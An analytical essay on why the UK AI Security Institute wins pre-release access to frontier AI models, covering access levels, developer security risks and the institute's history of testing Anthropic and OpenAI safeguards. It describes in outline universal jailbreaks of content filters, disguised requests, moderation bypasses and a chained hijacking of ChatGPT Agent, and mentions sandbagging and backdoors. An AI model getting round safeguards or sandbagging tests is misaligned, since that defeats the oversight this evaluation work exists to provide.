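# Technical credibility rather than market size as a basis for access to frontier AI models

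## What access before release means and what can secure it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and few companies can train one. The leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes let an outside body test a new model before customers or the public can use it. This is called pre-release or pre-deployment access. The tests, or evaluations, measure what the model can do, how it behaves and how well the safeguards added by its developer stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

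The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested many leading models on these terms, though it has no legal power to demand them. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers made information sharing voluntary and took no responsibility for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still relies on developers' goodwill. Britain also has a much smaller market than the EU, with about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million. Yet when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public over fears about its hacking abilities, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking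 in AI* (2026). An EU agency was testing a Mythos model by September, after negotiations between Brussels and the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

That agency was ENISA, which handles cybersecurity for the EU and has no role in enforcing the EU AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US government has its own testing body, CAISI, which it founded as the US AI Safety Institute and has renamed twice.

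The usual explanation for Britain's position is technical credibility, meaning that developers believe, with good reason, that AISI will find things worth knowing and handle their models safely. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on what "access" means, since the word covers very different arrangements.

### Degrees of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access arrangements by what the tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

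| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, including versions without refusal training; read its written reasoning; switch input and output filters off | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Also train the model further on chosen data, see token probabilities, see how the filters respond | Also the methods behind the developer's own evaluations, and settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days |
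| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal states; examine the filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

At AL1 the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, which is enough to find many dangerous capabilities and some jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards). The model's written reasoning helps the tester distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining to do it. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so finding no problems may only mean that they never tried the right prompt. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

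AL2 gives testers grey-box access, which lets them see the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95. A tester with AL2 who knows which answer to check can calculate its probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. AL2 also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on data the tester chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour that stays hidden under ordinary questioning, and so gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. Testers with AL2 can still miss behaviour that appears neither in the model's outputs nor after fine-tuning.

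AL3 gives testers access to the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and its gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter a measure of its output). Testers can then look for internal patterns associated with lying or sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test. Most of the evidence that this works comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, working from public information, knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box methods like these on a closed commercial model. Even this level of access would not certify a model as safe, and the UK government said from the start that AISI would not aim to do so.

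The time evaluators are given limits what they can do with every other kind of access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, a team can run the tests it already has, but it usually cannot build new ones or repeat those that failed. Extra documents help little if the team has no time to read them. Access to token probabilities can save some time, because evaluators need fewer samples to reach the same precision.

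AISI's access does not fit a single level. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it several versions of their safeguard filters, with scores and design details, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits this non-public material with improving its evaluations. The time allowed in the Sonnet 4.5 case falls well short of AL1. According to The Star, the institute's researchers also receive no information about how the top models are trained. So "Britain tested the model" can mean that the institute examined the safeguards in depth but everything else rather shallowly.

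### What a developer puts at risk

Developers have reasons to hold back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk for RUSI, a London defence think tank:

- theft of the model, either by copying its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or by training an imitation on its outputs;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it;
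- manipulation of the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive material;
- compromise of a tester's login credentials;
- access that stays open after the testing period ends.

Any of these risks may lead to weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. The paper rates each risk for each type of access, and permission to alter a model's internals scores worst overall. Read-only access to internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Plain querying is among the safest types, but the paper still rates its jailbreak risk as high, because a tester who gets past the safeguards has found a method an attacker would want.

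One of the paper's examples is close to the situation that developers fear. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The paper's ratings are weaker evidence. They rest on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, the paper describes them as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which covers private and independent evaluators but not government regulators. Government testers still present many of the same hazards, since their credentials can also leak.

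Some of the proposed controls depend on the tester's credibility. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical measures, such as expiring credentials and secure computing environments, to the developer. They make the developer and tester jointly responsible for every contractual measure and nearly every procedural one, including staff screening, secure storage of transcripts, and prompt notice of a breach. The developer cannot carry out these shared measures alone, so it has to trust the tester to do its share. A tester with a careless security record is a worse partner, however good its researchers are.

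### Four grounds for access

Technical credibility is the first of four grounds on which an outsider might get a model early. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, argues for it as a European strategy, because institutes with competent staff who understand where AI is heading could build lasting relationships with developers. But secret knowledge can easily be mistaken for technical skill. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. If developers come to AISI for what British intelligence knows about weapons or cyberattacks, an equally talented team without those secrets would be less useful to them.

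Market leverage is the influence a jurisdiction gains from a developer's wish to sell there. It works only if the threat to shut the developer out is believable, and the threat becomes less believable as the product becomes more useful. Grimm argues that European governments need American frontier models for cyber defence because the European alternatives are too weak. That dependence would leave them with little leverage despite their large market.

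Legal power is a right to demand information or access and to punish refusal. The AI Office has such powers under the AI Act. Such a law can compel a developer that has no interest in the tester's findings, which credibility cannot do. It is probably weakest when the developer has not yet offered the model in the jurisdiction, which is when pre-release testing happens.

The fourth ground is the consent, or the pressure, of the home government, which for most frontier models is the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI regained access after 17 days. Home-government pressure can also help a tester. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual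 budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless shared safeguard details with CAISI as well as with AISI. A small budget does not prove that CAISI's team is weak, but its standing with its own government is an obvious alternative to technical credibility as an explanation for that sharing.

### When a developer will share

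These grounds fit together if one treats access as an exchange. A developer shares when what it expects to gain exceeds what it expects to lose:

q·F + R + G + C > r·L + D + S + H

On the left, q is the chance that the tester finds a serious flaw the developer's staff missed, F is the value of learning about it before release, R is the gain in reputation, G is official goodwill, and C is the expected cost of refusing, through legal penalties or lost sales. On the right, r is the chance of a leak, L is the damage it would do, D is the loss from delay, S is staff time, and H is the expected harm from the home government's displeasure. Legal power and market leverage raise C, which is close to zero for Britain, while credibility raises q and lowers r.

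Some of these terms are better supported than others. The Star reports that AISI's testers broke through the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours, and that companies try to fix what the institute finds, so F is plainly above zero. R could be negative, because a published list of flaws is embarrassing, but AISI limits that danger by keeping much of its research private. Goodwill is the most speculative term. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies that cooperate with governments on oversight could gain privileged access to government resources, but this is an argument about what might happen.

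In this invented example, the tester has no legal power or market leverage (C = 0). A missed flaw would cost the developer $40 million, and a leak would cost it $200 million.

| | Ordinary team | Better team | Better team, home government objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of findings (q × 40) | 2 (q = 5%) | 10 (q = 25%) | 10 |
| Reputation and goodwill | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Expected gain** | **4** | **12** | **12** |
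| Leaks (r × 200) | 2 (r = 1%) | 1 (r = 0.5%) | 1 |
| Delay and staff time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Home-government displeasure | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| **Expected cost** | **5** | **4** | **19** |
| Decision | Refuse | Share | Refuse |

The better team reverses the decision, but the objection reverses it back. With these values, a still better team would have to find a serious missed flaw more than 42% of the time to win access despite the objection. A perfect tester, who always found the flaw and never leaked, would be worth 42 to the developer at a cost of 3, so an objection worth more than 39 would defeat any tester. Skill can add no more than the flaws are worth, but a government that controls export licences and large contracts can push H far higher.

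The inequality applies to each further step of access as well as to the first. Showing a tester the filter scores raises both the chance of a useful finding and the risk of a damaging leak, and the developer can agree to one step and refuse the next. A legal penalty large enough to make a reluctant developer grant access gives it no reason to offer more than the law requires. Credibility should therefore affect how much access a tester gets even more than whether it gets any.

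### What would count as evidence

If technical credibility explains who gets access, developers should give deeper access to testers whose earlier findings led to fixes. They should also give access to good private evaluators that have no market, legal powers or state secrets. A public body with strong powers but few skilled testers should get access later than AISI does, or get less of it.

If AISI got access before it had achieved anything, that would count against technical credibility as the explanation, and there is some sign of this. AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it had political goodwill before it had a track record. Equal access for a much weaker team with a friendly home government would also count against the explanation. Praise from developers should carry little weight either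 way, because a company loses nothing by offering it. For example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

Britain's close alliance with Washington could explain its lead over the EU on Mythos as well as the quality of its team could. Australia and Canada are a better comparison because both are also close American allies with their own institutes, yet neither received Mythos for safety testing in April. This suggests that alliance alone was not enough, though Australia's centre opened only this year and may have been too new.

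The White House request is the closest case to an experiment. AISI's skill hardly changed in 17 days, so the interruption isolates the effect of the home government and shows that credibility was not sufficient to secure access. It doesn't show whether credibility was necessary. Testing that would require a case where a team's skill changed while its political standing stayed the same, and such cases are hard to find because a good team tends to gain allies in government as it improves.

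## How the UK institute built its team and won its first agreements

Britain obtained its first promise of early access to frontier models before it had a team that could test them. In April 2023 the government announced an AI taskforce modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. In May, a month before the taskforce got its chair, Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he moved the conversation from economic opportunities to risks, invited the three to a summit that November and persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release, an agreement no other country had.

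Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated those words with the companies, but not what they meant in practice. The officials first asked for the model weights. The companies refused because they had spent millions protecting the weights from theft and because other governments, democratic or not, could then ask for the same. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. British testers had not yet found anything that would justify the risk of sharing the weights.

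The two sides still had to settle who could watch the tests. If the models stayed on the companies' computers, staff there could see the questions and perhaps adjust a model to pass. According to TIME, they compromised: the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would type no classified information into the models and would use harmless stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explains that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

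### The Bletchley Park pledge

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies supported its statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI, as well as the three from Downing Street. Sunak presented the statement as a landmark agreement to test new models before their release, but the text is much weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. No company committed to handing over a particular model or allowing a particular amount of time for testing.

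In the statement, governments also accepted a growing role in seeing that outside testers evaluate the models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". This clause looks more important now than it probably did then. Read literally, it makes the United States responsible for the testing of American models and gives Britain a place only as a partner.

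Sunak launched AISI on the second day of the summit. The new institute took over the taskforce's researchers, chair and advisory board, but it did not automatically get the access to models that companies had pledged to the taskforce. The UK government wrote only that it "will seek" the same for the institute. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all welcomed AISI in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, but none of them mentioned giving it access to a model.

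### Hiring the team

The chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says he had £100 million in initial funding and answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He had been an early investor in Anthropic, and The Star reports that he sold his stake after joining.

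When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the government's total frontier research experience grew from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 years by the end of October. Headcounts are easier to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and DSIT (2026) gives over 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in total is hard to reconcile with DSIT's, since the institute also employs policy and operations staff.

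Many recruits came from the companies whose models they would test, or from the small group of organisations around them. The first researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and two non-profits that study risks from advanced AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, joined in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. Irving and Chris Summerfield, now the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Developers deciding whether to share a model were often dealing with former colleagues, and CEPA credits the hires from DeepMind and other laboratories with helping to build trust with the companies.

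The taskforce also drew on outside expertise. One partner was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the research centre behind ARC Evals, joined the advisory board. Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also joined the board. By the end of October 2023 the taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

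Pay was an obstacle to hiring. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth's second progress report conceded, as quoted in Computer Weekly. The Star reports that staff below the senior leadership earned at most £145,000 a year, and that many had given up packages worth millions of dollars. The government has since offered much more for the top research job, though still little by AI companies' standards. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000, while its *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500 for running the whole organisation. The head of research would therefore earn at least £67,500 more than the director.

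AISI also needed to hire quickly. Candidates in this field typically go from application to first day in about a week, which the usual civil service process of fair and open competition can't match. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the exemptions it gave AISI from 2024. The law lets the Commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission piloted "class approvals", which allowed the institute to hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and selection method. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report regularly on how it used the exceptions. The Commission then expanded the pilot and extended the approach to other organisations.

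A drawback of these exceptions is that the jobs can be temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month appointment. An institute that depends on such contracts has to keep recruiting new staff or persuading current staff to stay.

In May 2024, AISI also announced plans for an office in San Francisco, to recruit people who already lived there and to work more closely with the American government.

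The government promised in 2023 to keep funding at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now gives its budget as £66 million a year, so the £360 million that The Star reports must cover several years. AISI also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. Computing power matters more for AISI's own research, such as training models further or studying their internal workings, than for testing a closed model on its developer's servers.

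### The dispute of spring 2024

Six months after Bletchley, the pledge had led to little pre-release access. Politico reported in spring 2024 that only Google DeepMind had shared a model with AISI before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without letting the institute test it first. Anthropic's Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

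Whether the companies had broken a promise depends on which promise is meant. The Bletchley statement did not oblige them to submit anything. The commitment of May 2023 was more specific, but nobody published its details, and "early or priority access" might reasonably mean a few days' head start on some models. Sunak described the deal in stronger terms than either. Still, only one of the three companies that made the original promise appears to have kept it a year later, and the other two had been training and releasing models in the meantime.

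AISI's account was more positive. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and recalled that the chancellor had announced a test of one unreleased model in that year's Budget. He did not name the model, but it was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later reported the institute had tested before launch. Two of TIME's sources said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known. So the first developer to give the institute access had seen no valuable finding from it beforehand, and apparently got none from the test either.

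Meanwhile, the institute could show its ability by testing models that anyone could use. In February 2024 it published a list of the kinds of tests it was developing. In May it published its first technical results, from tests run in April on publicly available models, and reported that even basic jailbreaks got past the models' safeguards. It also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free of charge. The institute needed no developer's permission for any of this, and the work gave the companies a basis for judging the team.

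Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about three months after Claude 3, and this time AISI tested the model before its release. The team's growth may not explain the change, because several other things had happened in the same few months. Politico's report had embarrassed the companies. In April, Britain and the United States had signed an agreement to develop tests together. In May, at a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies had committed to identifying and managing the risks of their models.

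### The first joint tests

The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the April agreement, under which the two countries' institutes would share methods, test models jointly and exchange staff. In August 2024 the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. Late that year the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

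*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes the methods AISI had by then. The institute ran automated tests of hundreds of questions to measure a model's abilities quickly. Specialists in a particular threat, such as cyberattacks, tested the model in more depth with realistic scenarios. In "uplift" studies, which resemble randomised trials, the institute measured whether novices or students did better at a potentially harmful task with a model's help than without it. For o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as for Gemini Ultra, the testers relied on the harmless stand-ins agreed in 2023.

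TIME reports that the institutes' joint work on Claude found the model better than any other they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The first result mainly helps governments, which want to know how fast the technology is moving. The second is more directly useful to Anthropic, and later tests of this kind led to fixes.

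Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks and that, given AISI's access at the time, some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could only be run inside the companies. The institute also lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine model weights. Irving left open the possibility of asking for the weights again if the institute built a team that could use them, whereas in 2023 the request had come before the team.

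By November 2024 AISI had evaluated 16 models. TIME could confirm that it had tested at least three frontier models before launch, so most of the 16 may well have been already public when AISI tested them. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that officials said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". This is the simplest form of the credibility argument, but it comes from the people with the most reason to make it.

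### A new name and a series of agreements

AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. The change came in the same week as a summit in Paris, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety (Fortune, 2025). Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, made a very similar point when he announced the new name. The institute kept testing models under that name. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) counts more than 30 tested by the end of that year and describes the new name as reflecting a more focused remit. The timing of Kyle's announcement suggests that the government also cared how Washington saw the institute.

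A day before the change, Kyle and Amodei signed a memorandum, the first of a series with individual developers.

| Date | Developer | Published provisions on AISI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Continued joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and work to reduce those risks |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Possible expansion of the existing partnership, including a programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards |
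| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Shared data, joint publications and research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | Methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations |

The Canadian developer Cohere also signed a memorandum in 2025. According to Beaumont, the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI.

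These documents commit the companies to very little. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has one paragraph on AISI and no clause on access before release. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research, start-ups and the economy. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, cooperation "may include" an expanded partnership with AISI but does not have to. Both memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

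The Google DeepMind deal has the most detailed research programme. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out a "shared intent" to collaborate on the government's AI plans and on security. MLex's *Google DeepMind, UK govt sign agreement on AI opportunities and security* (2025) says the deal lasts 36 months. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes AISI's part of the deal as foundational research on security and safety. This deal isn't binding either, and DSIT (2025) says it involves no financial commitments.

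Microsoft's agreement with the AI Security Institute is known only from two announcements. The institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the scope in three short paragraphs. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* adds that the work includes testing the company's frontier models, but does not commit Microsoft to testing them before release. Microsoft announced a parallel agreement with CAISI on the same day.

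The terms of access are probably set out in separate contracts rather than in the published memoranda. The memoranda allow for such contracts, since they are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and DSIT's annual report refers to "access agreements with the major frontier developers". The memoranda don't show which models those agreements cover, how much notice a developer must give, how long the testers get or who decides what they may publish. AISI's publications fill only some of these gaps because it keeps many results private for security and intellectual property reasons.

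Even the depth of access is uncertain. AISI advertises "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches", which may cover safeguards but apparently not training. Britain would have no remedy under a voluntary memorandum if a developer stopped sharing. Two developers did stop for a time in September 2026, at the White House's request.

### Skill against the other explanations

Sunak's convening power best explains the promise of May 2023. The three executives had no British test results to go on, but they had an invitation from a head of government and a summit at which refusal would have looked bad. Convening power explains much less of what followed. The EU, France, Germany, Canada and Japan all joined the same Bletchley statement, but none had a comparable record of pre-release testing by the time of Claude Mythos in 2026. The joint tests and all the memoranda came after Sunak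 lost office in the summer of 2024.

Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was the first company to share a model with AISI. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute access beforehand, as press reports confirmed that summer. A spokesperson said only that the company had shared the model with AISI. By the March release, AISI had a larger team and a longer record than when it tested Gemini Ultra, so neither location nor skill was sufficient to secure early access. Having DeepMind nearby may have helped AISI more with recruitment than with access to models.

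Good evidence about people supports the case for intelligence ties. The director of GCHQ sits on the advisory board, and the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer. Microsoft gave "national security expertise" as one of its reasons for working with AISI and CAISI, but it listed technical and scientific expertise too, without saying which it valued more. The testers typed no secrets into the models, however, and much of their work, such as measuring software engineering ability, requires no classified knowledge. Such knowledge is more useful for designing tests and judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

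The alliance with Washington began to matter later than one might expect. AISI tested Gemini Ultra before the agreement of April 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, two months before the American institute had its own deal with Anthropic. The alliance better explains AISI's access to OpenAI's models, since the first pre-release test of one that TIME could confirm was of o1, after OpenAI had signed with the Americans. The ties have grown since then. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership is "very robust" and rests on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The White House's memorandum of understanding with the UK also provides for staff exchanges between CAISI and AISI.

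Developers may also have cooperated to avoid legislation. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and that November the government still planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. The joint tests took place during this period. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interprets the companies' enthusiasm for voluntary testing as part of an effort to avoid strict rules in both countries. The UK law has not been passed, and a science minister has since suggested that the voluntary system could remain (MLex, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*).

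If the companies had cooperated mainly out of fear of legislation, they should have cooperated less as the threat receded. Google's conduct over Gemini 2.5 Pro fits that pattern, but the agreements that followed do not. Voluntary sharing may also have helped reduce the threat, because it gives ministers less reason to legislate. The memoranda suggest a commercial motive as well. Anthropic's covers the use of AI in government services, and a company hoping to work with the British state has a reason to help one of its institutes, even though the text rules out any effect on procurement.

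The order of events suggests that the promise came from politics, and gives some support to the view that the team's skill helped turn it into tests. From November 2023 to June 2024, Britain had the same prime minister and intelligence agencies and gained no new powers over AI developers. During that time its technical team grew to more than 30 people and published its first results, and Anthropic went from releasing a model without a British test to allowing one. This is close to the kind of case that would support the credibility explanation, in which a team's skill changes but its political standing does not. It is not a clean case because the agreement with Washington and the bad press that spring may also have influenced Anthropic.

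The institute's technical skill also depended on political support. Bradley attributes its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent", and the first three made the fourth possible. Sunak's government provided £100 million and a chair who reported to the prime minister, and from 2024 the Civil Service Commission let AISI avoid the normal hiring process. Without that kind of support, another government would probably struggle to hire a similar team.

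## What the institute's testing gives developers and what it changes

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI. Both companies chose what to include, so the accounts are most useful where they describe a specific flaw and what the company did about it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into regular access at several stages of model development. The testers worked mainly on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Before release, AISI and CAISI each tested several versions of these filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

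The testers found several ways past the filters, such as supplying false context or disguising a harmful request. They also built software that improved weak attacks automatically, and used it to produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses one at a time. After an earlier universal jailbreak, it decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. A company is unlikely to redesign its defences just to be polite to a government, though it might make a small repair for that reason.

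AISI began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on systems including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product or how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. AISI also found settings that let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system, and OpenAI corrected them.

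Both companies gave the testers far more than a customer would get. Anthropic's list covers AISI and CAISI together, while OpenAI's covers AISI alone.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | A range from unprotected to fully protected | Versions with some guardrails removed |
| Unreleased safeguards | Several early versions of its filters | Prototypes of its safeguard systems |
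| Internal documents | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, detailed content rules | Safeguard design, guidance on biological misuse |
| Signals during testing | Scores from the filters | Written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse |
| Contact | Daily channels at critical times | Roughly weekly meetings |

OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This made the testing faster, but a real attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of the flaws AISI found. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of the testing. Developing a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

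### Repeated testing

Both companies prefer repeated testing to a single evaluation before launch. A single evaluation can reveal flaws but can't show whether the repairs work. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again, a cycle that continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers had more practice and inside information in August than in May, so if universal attacks had still become harder to build, the safeguards had probably improved.

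OpenAI also built special test configurations around AISI's earlier results. That took staff time, so it is better evidence than praise. The credibility explanation also predicts this sequence, in which AISI's findings led to fixes and OpenAI then gave the testers more to work with. By July 2026, AISI was also stress-testing the monitors that frontier companies run internally.

In July 2025, CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

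CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI, but these findings show a capable team, so its access to OpenAI may rest on skill as well as on its place in the American government. The overlap also makes AISI's own contribution harder to isolate. Anthropic mostly credits "government red-teamers", meaning people who attack a system to improve it, without saying which government they worked for. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, attributes the improvements at both companies to CAISI's work with AISI.

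OpenAI's account suggests that a British tester can give developers help that CAISI does not, because CAISI worked on agent security while AISI worked on biological safeguards. But AISI was not OpenAI's only source of help with those safeguards. The company reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on them across three campaigns, as well as work with other outside partners.

### Threat knowledge, software and public figures

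Anthropic and OpenAI both say they value the combination of machine learning skill and national security expertise. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence.

Developers can hire biologists and security researchers, but hiring doesn't give them access to classified intelligence about what attackers are planning. It is hard to tell how much such intelligence has mattered in practice. A good private team might also have found the flaws described in the 2025 accounts, which are mostly ways around filters or errors in a product's settings. Classified intelligence may have guided the choice of what to test, but neither company gives an example.

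AISI also offers free evaluation software, Inspect, which handles tasks including prompting, tool use and having one model grade another's answers. AISI has added dozens of ready-made tests, along with tools for isolating AI agents and analysing the long records of their actions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including in the United States.

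Developers can download Inspect without sharing a model, so it can't be what they receive in exchange for access. It probably helps AISI's reputation, because anyone can examine how the institute builds its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, private testers and developers, which would keep AISI influential even if it lost some of its early access. In June 2026 AISI also published a playbook describing its wider testing system, with links to its public code. AISI suggests that other organisations could use the playbook as a model for "building their own AISI". A new European body could save much engineering work this way, though it would still have to recruit staff.

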